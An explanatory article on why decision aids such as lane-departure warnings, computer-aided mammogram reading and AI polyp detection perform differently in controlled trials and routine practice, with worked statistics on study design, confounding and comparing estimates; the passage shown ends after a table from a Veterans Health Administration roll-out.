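# When decision aids pass controlled tests and disappoint in use: evidence from medicine, courts, schools and AI

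## What decision aids are and how their tests can disagree

A decision aid is a tool that gives advice, a warning or a score to a person who then makes the decision. In many cars, for example, a lane-departure warning uses a camera to track the painted lines and beeps or shakes the wheel when the car drifts over one. The system does not steer, so the driver may correct course, ignore the warning or switch it off for good. Hospital software that flags patients who may have sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) is also a decision aid, as are the risk scores that some judges see before they set bail.

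A decision aid can be accurate and still change nothing, because a person has to act on what it reports. *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* (2017), a release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US group, describes a study of 631 lane-drift crashes in which 34% of the drivers were physically incapacitated. Even a perfectly timed warning does little for a driver who cannot respond.

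Evidence about decision aids comes from controlled evaluations, which are any tests under conditions the investigators set, and from deployment data, which are records of how people use an aid in routine practice and what happens afterward. The two have disagreed for several well-known aids, including computer-aided reading of mammograms. Deciding which to believe first requires knowing what kind of study produced each result, since both terms cover many kinds.

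### The kinds of evidence

The easiest test is to run the aid on past records whose outcomes the investigators already know. They often report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the aid scores a random person who had the outcome higher than a random person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two patients who developed sepsis had scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three who did not had scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each patient who developed sepsis with each who did not gives six pairs. The patient who developed sepsis has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

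An AUC measures only how well an aid ranks patients. How many alarms are false also depends on where the hospital sets the cut-off and on the base rate, which is how often the condition occurs in the group. If an aid catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of non-cases, nine in ten of its alarms will be correct in a test set where half the patients are cases. On a ward where one patient in a hundred is a case, the same aid will give 90 correct alarms and 990 false ones for every 10,000 patients, so only one alarm in twelve will be correct. The test also involves no nurses or doctors, so it can't show whether the aid would change what they do.

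In a reader study, radiologists read the same images with and without the aid, and investigators compare their performance. A simulation makes a similar comparison using mock patients or a driving simulator. Either method can show that an aid is able to change a person's judgement. But the readers know they are in a study, their answers don't affect any patient's care, and disease is often far more common in the image set than in a clinic.

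In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the aid, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients die with the aid and 50 of 1,000 die without it. The risk ratio is the rate of the outcome with the aid divided by the rate without it, here 4% over 5%, or 0.80. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions, runs from 0.53 to 1.20. It includes 1 because luck alone could easily produce a gap of ten deaths. With ten times as many patients and the same death rates, the interval would narrow to between 0.70 and 0.91. Researchers call a result statistically significant when the interval excludes 1, as this one does.

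A trial mostly leaves out the ordinary conditions in which an aid is used. Hospitals that volunteer may be more enthusiastic than most, and the investigators train and watch the staff. Doctors who see alerts for half their patients may also start treating the other half differently, which makes the aid look weaker than it is.

A randomised roll-out addresses some of these problems. Hospitals or schools are chosen at random to get the aid, or get it in random order, and staff then use it as in ordinary practice. The trial therefore measures the effect of making the aid available, including when staff ignore its warnings, which is usually what a buyer wants to know. But because patients in the same hospital resemble each other, randomising twenty hospitals with 50,000 patients in total gives a less precise estimate than randomising 50,000 patients individually.

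Many hospitals compare their own results before and after introducing an aid instead of running a randomised trial. If the death rate fell from 5% to 4%, the aid may have caused the fall, or a new antibiotic routine may have. The hospital may also have bought the aid after an unusually bad year, and the death rate may simply have returned to normal. A before-and-after study without a comparison site cannot distinguish between these explanations.

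Other studies compare users with non-users over the same period. Their main risk is confounding, which occurs when the groups differ in something other than the aid that also affects the outcome. For example, doctors might use an aid that has no effect for 1,000 patients, 800 of whom are severely ill, and not use it for another 1,000, 200 of whom are severely ill. If 10% of severe and 2% of mild patients die, there are 84 deaths with the aid and 36 without it, so the aid appears to more than double mortality.

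Confounding can also make an aid look more effective than it is. *Effects of lane departure warning on police-reported crash rates* (Cicchino, 2018) found 18% fewer relevant crashes among cars with the warning, but 11% fewer after adjusting for differences between drivers. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) found the same pattern in a far larger dataset. The study, by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, compared crashes in which a car ran off the road with crashes in which another vehicle hit it from behind, which no lane warning can prevent. Cars with only the warning had 20,530 road departures and 98,405 rear-end strikes, while cars with no lane system had 133,761 and 586,899. Relative to rear-end strikes, cars with the warning therefore had about 8% fewer road departures. After adjustment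 for driver age, sex, vehicle model and other factors, the estimated reduction was 2%, with an interval from −1% to 5%.

Adjustment can account only for differences that somebody recorded. Researchers can look for the effects of unrecorded differences by checking whether a device appears to help where it could hardly do so. IIHS (2024) reported such a check on a Nissan feature that keeps the car centred in its lane (it steers, so it is more than a decision aid). Cars with both this feature and lane-departure prevention had 44% fewer lane-departure crashes, but the feature's apparent benefit was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little use for it. Better headlights on the same cars may explain part of the apparent benefit.

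In a natural experiment, the randomness comes from an event or rule that determines who gets the aid, but that neither the users nor the investigators chose for that purpose. Examples are a software outage or a rule that a school's system flags pupils who score above 70. Pupils at 69 and 71 are nearly alike, so a jump in outcomes at the cut-off probably comes from the flag. This result applies to pupils near the cut-off, and we can infer little from it about those at 95. The comparison also fails if something else, such as extra tutoring, starts at the same score.

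Many of the "controlled evaluations" of decision aids were accuracy tests or simulations, not randomised trials. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed 903 AI devices on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list. Clinical studies were reported for 505 of the devices. Of these studies, 12 were randomised, 41 were prospective but not randomised, 193 were retrospective, and 259 had no design stated in the public documents.

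Radiology papers show the same tilt. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, sorted them into six levels: technical feasibility, stand-alone accuracy, the radiologist's performance, the choice of treatment, the patient's outcome and costs to society. Of 421 newer papers, 57% dealt with stand-alone accuracy. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices to a registered trial. They found trials through the FDA's summary pages, so they will have missed some, but hardly enough to change the conclusion. When deployment data disappoint after an evaluation of this sort, there was often no randomised trial for them to contradict.

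### What a gap is made of

Suppose a trial and a set of hospital records give different risk ratios for the same aid. Each estimate is the aid's true effect in that setting, plus whatever bias the method introduces, plus chance. Subtract one from the other:

observed gap = difference in true effects + difference in biases + chance

(For risk ratios the terms are logarithms, because ratios combine by multiplication and their logarithms by addition.)

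The first term is large when, for example, nurses in the trial acted on the alerts and nurses elsewhere dismissed them. Each study is then right about the place it studied. The second term is large when one of the studies measures the effect wrongly, as in the invented example of the useless aid and the sicker patients.

Drug research has real examples of both. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies that copy a named trial as closely as patient records allow. Two of these studies used data on US veterans, and their results did not match the trial's. In the veterans' data 98.8% of patients were men, compared with 66% in the trial, so the mismatch may reflect a genuine difference in effect between the two populations. A Swedish study copied IDEAL, a trial of when to start dialysis, and found mortality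 ratios of 0.96 to 0.97, in line with the trial. Conventional analyses pointed the opposite way solely because of survivor bias. Patients who start dialysis late must have lived long enough to do so, which makes waiting look safe.

Readers cannot tell from the size of a gap between two studies' results how much each cause contributed to it. They can use the studies' own numbers to estimate the likely size of the part due to chance, but not of the other parts. Biases can also cancel out, so two studies that agree may both be wrong.

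The lane-departure figures, 11% in one study and 2% in the other, show how hard it can be to tell why two tests disagree. Cicchino counted sideswipes and head-on collisions as well as single-vehicle crashes, while PARTS counted only cars that ran off the road alone, and its cars were newer. Neither dataset showed whether the warning was on. Earlier research had found much bigger benefits, including 53% fewer relevant injury crashes among Volvos in Sweden. According to IIHS, Cicchino estimated that the American results would have been similar if drivers had never switched the warning off. If so, much of the gap between the American and earlier results comes from a true difference in how people used the device. But nobody knows how often drivers in the earlier studies had the warning on, so the estimate is a plausible guess.

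### Grades of disagreement, and a test

Later evidence can contradict an earlier result to different degrees. In a reversal, it shows an effect in the opposite direction that chance doesn't explain, as when an aid that seemed to reduce deaths now seems to increase them. An effect can also disappear, which means the new estimate is close to no difference and its confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out the original benefit. Shrinkage is milder because the benefit remains but is smaller.

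Two tests can also seem to conflict merely because one result is statistically significant and the other is not. The statistician Andrew Gelman gave an example in a blog post, *the difference* (2005). One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 10. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14.1, which chance could easily produce. Gelman pointed out in *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) that even p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, which most researchers would read as "nothing there" and "very strong evidence", are only about 1.5 standard errors apart.

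The remedy is to test the difference between the two estimates directly. *Interaction revisited* (Altman and Bland, 2003) shows how to do this using only published figures. For example, a trial might give a risk ratio of 0.80 (interval 0.70 to 0.91) and hospital records might give 0.88 (0.74 to 1.05).

1. Take natural logarithms of the two ratios: −0.223 and −0.128. They differ by 0.095.
2. Find each standard error by taking the width of the interval on the log scale and dividing by 3.92. This gives 0.067 and 0.089.
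3. Square these, add them and take the square root. The standard error of the difference is 0.112.
4. Divide 0.095 by 0.112. The result, z, is about 0.9.

A z of 0.9 is no evidence of a conflict, because chance alone produces values between −1.96 and 1.96 nineteen times in twenty. The table compares the same invented trial with four possible sets of records.

| Risk ratio in the records (95% interval) | z | Verdict |
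|---|---|---|
| 1.15 (1.05 to 1.26) | 4.5 | Reversal |
| 1.00 (0.95 to 1.05) | 3.1 | Disappearance |
| 0.94 (0.90 to 0.98) | 2.3 | Shrinkage |
| 0.88 (0.74 to 1.05) | 0.9 | Merely apparent conflict |

In the shrinkage row the two intervals overlap slightly, but the difference is still larger than chance readily explains. As Altman and Bland warned, checking for overlap cannot replace the calculation. They also required the two estimates to be independent, so a trial cannot be compared with records that include its own patients. How often two kinds of evidence disagree depends on the criterion used. In *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions*, Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that, across 346 drug questions, randomised and non-randomised evidence differed in statistical conclusion for 37.6% but differed beyond chance for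 only 15.6%.

A small z also doesn't prove that the two studies agree. In the worked example, the ratio of the two risk ratios is 1.10, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.37. The studies are too small to rule out that the aid worked a little better in the hospitals than in the trial, or that it lost its benefit entirely.

Whether two results agree can also depend on the scale used to compare them. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (2025) has an example in which a risk factor adds five percentage points in each of two groups, while the risk ratio is 2.0 in one and 1.33 in the other. A decision aid can show the reverse, with the same risk ratio in two settings but different absolute effects. If it cuts deaths by a fifth in a trial where 5% of patients would otherwise die, it saves ten lives per thousand. The same relative reduction on wards where 0.5%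 would die saves one. The two results agree on the log scale, but a hospital that expected to save ten lives per thousand would still be disappointed.

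## Computer-aided reading of mammograms

About five in every thousand women who get a routine mammogram have breast cancer, and radiologists probably miss fewer than one of those five. Companies developed computer-aided detection (CAD) in the 1990s to catch the cancers that radiologists miss. The program scanned a digitised film for patterns that resemble cancer, mainly specks of calcium and dense masses, and marked each one.

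*Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, explains the FDA's rules for how radiologists should use the marks. They first read the films unaided, then turned on the marks and looked again at each marked spot. A mark could lead them to call a woman back for more tests when they would otherwise have cleared her. But they were not to dismiss a spot they found suspicious because the program hadn't marked it, since the program missed cancers too. Nearly all the marks were false alarms. Radiologists in one early study rejected 97.4% of them. At two to four marks per woman, radiologists would have to reject several thousand marks for every cancer they had overlooked.

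The FDA approved the first program for computer-aided detection (CAD) in 1998. In 2001 American radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began to cover it that year and raised its payment in 2002. By 2008 radiologists used CAD for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, and by 2012 the share in a large network of mammography registries was 83%. Medicare paid about $7 per use and many private insurers paid over $20, for a total of more than $400 million a year.

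### Early tests

The first evidence came from old films. In 2000, researchers estimated that radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and that computer-aided detection (CAD) could have prevented 77% of those misses. The 77% figure assumes that radiologists would have picked out every correct mark from the false ones and acted on it.

In the reader study *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read films from 120 women with and without CAD's marks. Thirty-one of the women had a cancer that the original reading had missed, so cancer was about fifty times as common as in a clinic. With CAD, the radiologists flagged 42.1% of the cancers instead of 32.2%, but they also flagged 23.9% of the women without cancer instead of 16.9%. In the test set, that is about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. If the same changes held for 1,000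 women at a clinic, five of them with cancer, radiologists using CAD would find an average of half a cancer more and raise about 70 more false alarms, or about 140 for each extra cancer found.

Other researchers worked in real clinics and used sequential reading, in which a radiologist records a verdict before seeing the computer's marks and another after. Freer and Ulissey (2001) did this for 12,860 women. The radiologists found 41 cancers unaided and 49 after seeing the marks, an increase of 19.5%, while the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

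In this design, radiologists may not withdraw a finding after seeing the program's marks, so the second count of detections can't be lower than the first. Even a worthless program would score at least zero, and probably more, because radiologists find some things just by looking at a film again.

The design also hides any harm CAD does to the first reading. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80 of 100 cancers. Knowing that the marks will follow, the same radiologist reads faster and finds 74, and the marks then bring the total back to 80. A sequential study would show an 8% increase in detection from CAD, even though the radiologist finds 80 cancers with or without it.

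Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher at the University of Chicago, raised this problem in a 2011 talk that the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2011) covered. He added that the opposite bias was also possible, because radiologists who expect colleagues to see their results may read the films with unusual care before turning on the marks. He could not tell from the published studies which bias was present. He calculated that CAD raised cancer detection by 9.3% and recalls by 12.4% across seven large sequential studies.

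The one large European randomised trial, by Gilbert and colleagues (2008), tested whether one radiologist with CAD could replace the two who normally read each mammogram in Britain. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review, gives the trial's results for 28,204 women. One reader with CAD found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers found 7.06. The single reader recalled more women, 3.9% against 3.4%. This is decent evidence that CAD could save a radiologist's time, at least for the experienced readers in the trial. But American clinics mostly had one reader both before and after adopting CAD, and the trial did not test the effect of adding CAD to a single reader.

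### Routine use in the United States

Joshua Fenton, a family physician at the University of California, Davis, led a large study of routine CAD use, published in 2007. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities adopted CAD during those years, which allowed a before-and-after comparison, and the other 36 never used it. In 2015 the radiologist Constance Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, from 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009.

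In the table, sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist flagged, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist cleared. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) is an early growth that is confined to the milk ducts and may or may not become invasive.

| | Fenton 2007: before CAD | Fenton 2007: after CAD | Lehman 2015: without CAD | Lehman 2015: with CAD |
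|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Of these, DCIS | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

At Fenton's seven facilities, recalls rose by almost a third and biopsies by a fifth, while cancer detection barely changed. The team estimated that CAD led to 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer detected. The recall figure is close to the 140 false alarms implied by the reader study. The match is partly luck, because the reader study used unusually difficult cancers, but a buyer who had corrected the early results for the base rate would not have been very surprised.

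The 2007 study was too small to rule out the increase in cancer detection that Freer and Ulissey reported. Only 156 women with cancer had mammograms at the seven facilities after CAD was introduced. Based on the published rates, the detection rate after CAD was 1.01 times the rate before it, with an interval of roughly 0.83 to 1.24. Freer and Ulissey's 19.5% increase falls within that interval.

In 2011, Fenton's group reported on records of 684,956 women and more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 90 facilities in seven states, according to the medical news site MDedge. Yee (2011), in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, reported that specificity was again lower with CAD and that sensitivity for invasive cancer was about the same. The researchers suggested that radiologists in ordinary practice might follow the rules for using the marks less strictly than radiologists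 in clinical studies do.

Lack of practice with CAD may also explain the disappointing results. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes favourable records from a single programme, in which Matthew Gromet's nine radiologists had each read an average of 13,201 mammograms with CAD, compared with an average of 821 in Fenton's first study. But when Lehman's team left out each radiologist's first year with CAD, the results did not change, so inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

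### Objections to the practice data

Nishikawa thought the before-and-after studies were the invalid ones, because the cancer detection rate returns to its old level even when CAD works. Suppose 100 new cancers become visible each year. Radiologists find 80 of them that year and the other 20 a year later, so their annual total is 80 new cancers plus 20 old ones, or 100. CAD then helps them find 90 of the new ones. In the first year with CAD, they find those 90 plus the 20 left over from the year before, or 110. From the second year, they find 90 new cancers plus 10 old ones, or 100. Ten women a year learn of their cancer a year sooner, but the detection rate is the same as it was before CAD.

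Measured sensitivity has a related flaw, which Levman (2013) illustrated with an invented clinic in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*. Researchers can count a cancer as missed only if it is found within a set period, usually a year. One that stays hidden until the next screening is counted as a correct all-clear. Levman's clinic finds 800 cancers a year and another 200 surface after a clear mammogram, so its measured sensitivity is 80%. CAD then finds 100 more that would have stayed hidden until the next screening, which raises measured sensitivity to 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8%. But those 100 cancers were there before CAD too, and counting them would have put the clinic's earlier sensitivity at 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7%. CAD therefore raises sensitivity by about nine percentage points, but the measured gain is less than two.

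Comparing sensitivity with and without CAD is valid when radiologists read the same films both ways, because every cancer that CAD adds then counts as a miss for the unaided reading. Fenton's studies compared different women, and Levman argued that this flaw substantially affected both of them. He thought it might even explain why the 2011 study found lower sensitivity with CAD than at facilities without it. His own arithmetic doesn't support that explanation, because the flaw makes a real gain look smaller but can't make it look like a loss.

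Both objections are sound, so flat detection rates and small differences in sensitivity are weak evidence against CAD, but the objections don't show that CAD helps. Nishikawa said that researchers should look for smaller, earlier cancers instead, but Diagnostic Imaging reported that in Fenton's 2011 data, radiologists found cancers at a similar size and stage with and without CAD. Levman pointed to the increase in DCIS as a sign of earlier detection. It may be, but some of those growths would never have caused harm.

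Counting interval cancers, those found between a clear mammogram and the next screening, avoids both problems. If CAD catches cancers that radiologists would have missed, there should be fewer interval cancers. Lehman's team found 0.76 per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.62 without it. The adjusted odds ratio, which is close to the risk ratio for an outcome this rare, was 1.14 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.50). CAD may therefore have prevented a few interval cancers, but a large benefit is unlikely.

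### The radiologists who read both ways

Lehman's most worrying result came from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without, and their adjusted odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with it (odds ratio 0.53, interval 0.29 to 0.97). Because each radiologist was compared with themselves, differences in skill between radiologists can't explain the gap.

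The same radiologist may still see different women at different clinics. Half of these radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms, and nobody recorded why they read the rest without it. They may have worked some days at a site that had not bought the software, or used CAD only for films that looked difficult. Across the whole study, 73% of the mammograms read with CAD came from women whose previous mammogram was about a year earlier, compared with 58% of those read without it. Radiologists catch a smaller share of cancers in recently screened women because the previous screening has already found the cancers that are easiest to detect.

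In this comparison, Lehman's team adjusted for that interval, age and race, but not for breast density, which makes tumours harder to see. Density was missing from 40% of the study's records for mammograms read without CAD. The 107 radiologists read 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which at five cancers per thousand means about 230 cancers. The six-point gap therefore amounts to only about 14 cancers.

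An earlier reader study by Taplin and colleagues suggests a plausible way CAD could cause harm. Radiologists in the study were less likely to flag a visible mass if CAD had left it unmarked, which the FDA's rule was supposed to prevent. Even so, Lehman's team rightly urged caution about the subgroup result. Their main finding, that CAD brought no measurable benefit, is much firmer. Fenton argued in an accompanying editorial that Medicare should stop paying for CAD, as Imaging Technology News (2015) reported.

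### Deep-learning readers

Current systems use deep learning, in which neural networks learn to recognize patterns associated with cancer from very large sets of labelled images. They also score each examination as a whole, and a clinic can use the scores to decide how much human attention each examination gets.

The Swedish MASAI trial, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), tested this use in 105,934 randomly assigned women. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. The AI also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or above, but the software hid the marks at first, and radiologists were instructed to turn them on only at the end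 of their reading.

Radiologists found 338 cancers with the AI and 262 without it (6.4 versus 5.0 per 1,000 women; ratio 1.29, confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). The number of false alarms was almost the same, at 772 with the AI and 765 without it, and the number of readings fell by 44%. The radiologists still used their own judgment when the AI flagged an examination. They were supposed to recall the roughly 1% of examinations it rated most suspicious unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of these.

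Results for the main outcome, interval cancers, took two more years. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its goal of showing that the AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. It did not show a decrease, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases" based on 82 interval cancers with the AI and 93 without it.

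Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, mostly because radiologists found more cancers at screening with AI. Including interval cancers, the AI group had 420 known cancers and the control group had 355. The trial assigned women at random, so about the same number in each group should have had cancer. Some of the 65 cancers missing from the control group's total are probably still growing, and radiologists will find them at a later screening. Others may be growths that would never have caused harm. Only later screening rounds can show how many there are of each, and the trial has not yet measured deaths.

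*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, the German study of routine use, which included 461,818 women at 12 sites. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the AI software. Radiologists decided case by case whether to use it, which created a serious bias. The worklist showed which examinations the AI had tagged as normal, and some radiologists read those in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The AI group therefore had more than its share of easy, cancer-free cases.

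Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 6.0 without it, a difference of 8%. When the researchers learned of the radiologists' habit, they changed their analysis plan to give most weight to cases in which the same readers, given the same AI tag, were about equally likely to use either viewer. This adjustment changed the rates to 6.7 and 5.7, a difference of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with no increase in recalls. More than half of the reported gain comes from the adjustment, but when the researchers tested their method on a simulated AI with no effect, it produced an average gain of only 0.8%.

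The system's "safety net" gives a more direct count. It alerted radiologists when they had cleared an examination that the AI rated highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women turned out to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues overstate the result when they write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, since each woman had a second reader who might have caught hers. The count also carries the bias of sequential reading.

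### Why trial and practice agree here

The test from the previous section gives a z of 0.9 for the difference between MASAI's 29% and PRAIM's adjusted 17.6%, so there is no sign of conflict. With PRAIM's unadjusted 8%, z would be about 2.0, at the usual threshold. The agreement therefore depends on an adjustment that the researchers had not planned, though they had a good reason to make it.

The two studies probably agree in part because MASAI closely resembled ordinary practice. It ran inside the national screening programme, and only 172 of 106,106 women opted out. Both studies compared the AI with two human readers, and both covered the first period of use, when, according to Nishikawa's arithmetic, detection can rise. Fenton and Lehman, however, included facilities that had used CAD for years. Some of the difference between the old and new software's results may therefore come from how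 long the software had been in use.

The newer systems also interrupt less. In the reader study of the old software, CAD put at least one mark on the films of 82% of the women without cancer. PRAIM's safety net appeared in 0.9% of examinations, and only after the radiologist had decided. The new systems may also be more accurate, but no trial has compared old and new software under the same conditions, so nobody can say how much each difference contributes.

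A system that performs well on past mammograms may still need adjustment when it is used on new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google system that caught more cancers than the first human reader on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. When the researchers ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they had to reset its threshold because the new images differed too much from the old ones.

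American screening, unlike European screening, uses one reader, yearly visits and three-dimensional images. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026) studied routine use of AI in American screening in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*. According to The ASCO Post, radiologists found 5.6 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI workflow and 4.6 with standard screening, while recalls rose from 10.6% to 11.1%. That is about five extra recalls for each extra cancer, compared with 157 in Fenton's first study. However, according to Radiology Business' *RadNet touts results from largest real-world analysis of AI-powered breast cancer screening*, the workflow could also send highly suspicious cases to a second breast specialist. The improvement is therefore only partly due to the software. One of the study's authors is chief science officer of RadNet, which offers the service.

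A follow-up in July 2026 suggests that AI helps general radiologists more than breast specialists. General radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations, according to DeepHealth, which sells the software. Breast specialists' rate did not change significantly, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported. But most of the MASAI radiologists read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year, and they also found more cancers with AI. PRISM, a randomised trial of 400,000 women, should provide better evidence for American clinics. It uses the same software as MASAI, according to the cardiologist Eric Topol.

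## Polyp detection in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and looks for polyps, which are growths on its lining. The most important polyps are adenomas, which are benign and mostly stay that way, though some turn into cancer over many years. The endoscopist usually removes them during the procedure, so a colonoscopy can prevent cancer as well as find it.

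The standard measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 136 gastroenterologists whose rates ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Patients of the top fifth had a 48% lower risk of interval cancer than those of the bottom fifth, and each additional percentage point of detection was associated with about 3% less cancer.

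Endoscopists miss about a quarter of adenomas, some because they lie behind folds where the camera never points and others because nobody notices them on the screen. The World Endoscopy Organization's statement *Benefits and challenges in implementation of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* cites an image review in which endoscopists had failed to recognise 14% of adenomas that were in plain view.

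Detection software can help only with adenomas that appear on the screen. It runs the live video through a neural network trained on images in which people have marked the polyps. When the network detects a possible polyp, the software draws a box around the spot on the monitor, and the endoscopist decides whether to look closer, remove it or move on. Unlike radiologists using the old mammogram software, endoscopists see the marks from the start, so most studies have to compare patients examined with the software to patients examined without it.

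### The trials and the first practice studies

In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection*, Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues pooled 44 randomised trials with 36,201 patients. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it, a risk ratio of 1.21 (interval 1.15 to 1.28). With the software, they also spent about half a minute longer withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of the searching, and removed almost two more harmless polyps in every ten examinations. Endoscopists generally knew whether the software was on, so extra effort may account for some of the gain.

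Eight non-randomised studies of ordinary practice, with 9,782 patients, gave a pooled risk ratio of 1.11 (interval 0.97 to 1.28). The researchers who pooled them concluded that the software did not improve detection in practice, and many specialists thought this refuted the trials. But the trial and practice estimates do not differ significantly. The log risk ratio is 0.191 in the trials (standard error 0.027) and 0.104 in practice (standard error 0.071). The difference of 0.086 has a standard error of 0.076, so z is about 1.1. The practice studies were too imprecise to show whether the software worked as well as in the trials or had no effect.

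A slightly different selection of studies made the result statistically significant, though the estimate was almost the same. Wei, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy in real-world clinical practice*, pooled 12 practice studies and got a ratio of 1.13 (interval 1.01 to 1.28).

Trial and practice results did conflict for one product, GI Genius, which Medtronic sells. Wei and colleagues found a ratio of 0.96 (interval 0.85 to 1.07) in its four practice studies, while Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, found a ratio of 1.15 (interval 1.08 to 1.22) in 11 randomised trials. The difference between the two has a z of 2.7. On these figures the benefit disappeared in practice, but four studies are not many, and a subgroup that stands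 out after the fact deserves some suspicion.

The best known of the disappointing GI Genius studies is *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*, from Stanford (Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues, 2023). The researchers installed the devices in one large outpatient unit for three months and used five other units as controls. They gave the endoscopists standard training and did not otherwise intervene. The endoscopists' detection rate was 41.8% before the devices were installed and 40.1% with them. They turned the software on in 97% of examinations, so lack of use can't explain the lack of improvement.

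Ladabaum's team wrote that their results "contrast sharply" with those of the trials. They suggested that some endoscopists may have dismissed polyps that the software left unmarked, or exposed the bowel wall less carefully because they trusted the software to catch what they missed. Both are possible, but the study had only 619 examinations in each period at the unit with the devices. After comparison with the control units, the odds ratio was 1.14, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.56. That interval includes the odds ratio of about 1.39 that corresponds to the pooled trial rates. The Stanford gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that the unit stopped using the software because of these findings.

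Other small practice studies had favourable results. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* reports that the detection rate of three endoscopists at a rural American centre rose from 30.1% to 35.8% after the centre introduced the software. The study had only three doctors and no comparison site, so its evidence is no stronger than the Stanford result.

### The Veterans roll-out

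*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports a randomised roll-out in the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces. Between October 2022 and February 2023, the agency equipped randomly selected facilities with GI Genius, a computer-aided detection device. The researchers assigned each control facility a random date so that they could compare its records before and after that date, as they did for the equipped facilities. Endoscopists worked as usual, and the researchers took the outcomes from national databases.

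The study covered 334,200 colonoscopies, more than nine times as many as the 44 pooled trials together.

| | Sites | Endoscopists | Colonoscopies before / after | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With devices | 42 | 269 | 71,594 / 35,399 | 50.7% | 54.9% |
| Without devices | 97 | 547 | 151,792 / 75,415 | 51.8% | 51.1% |

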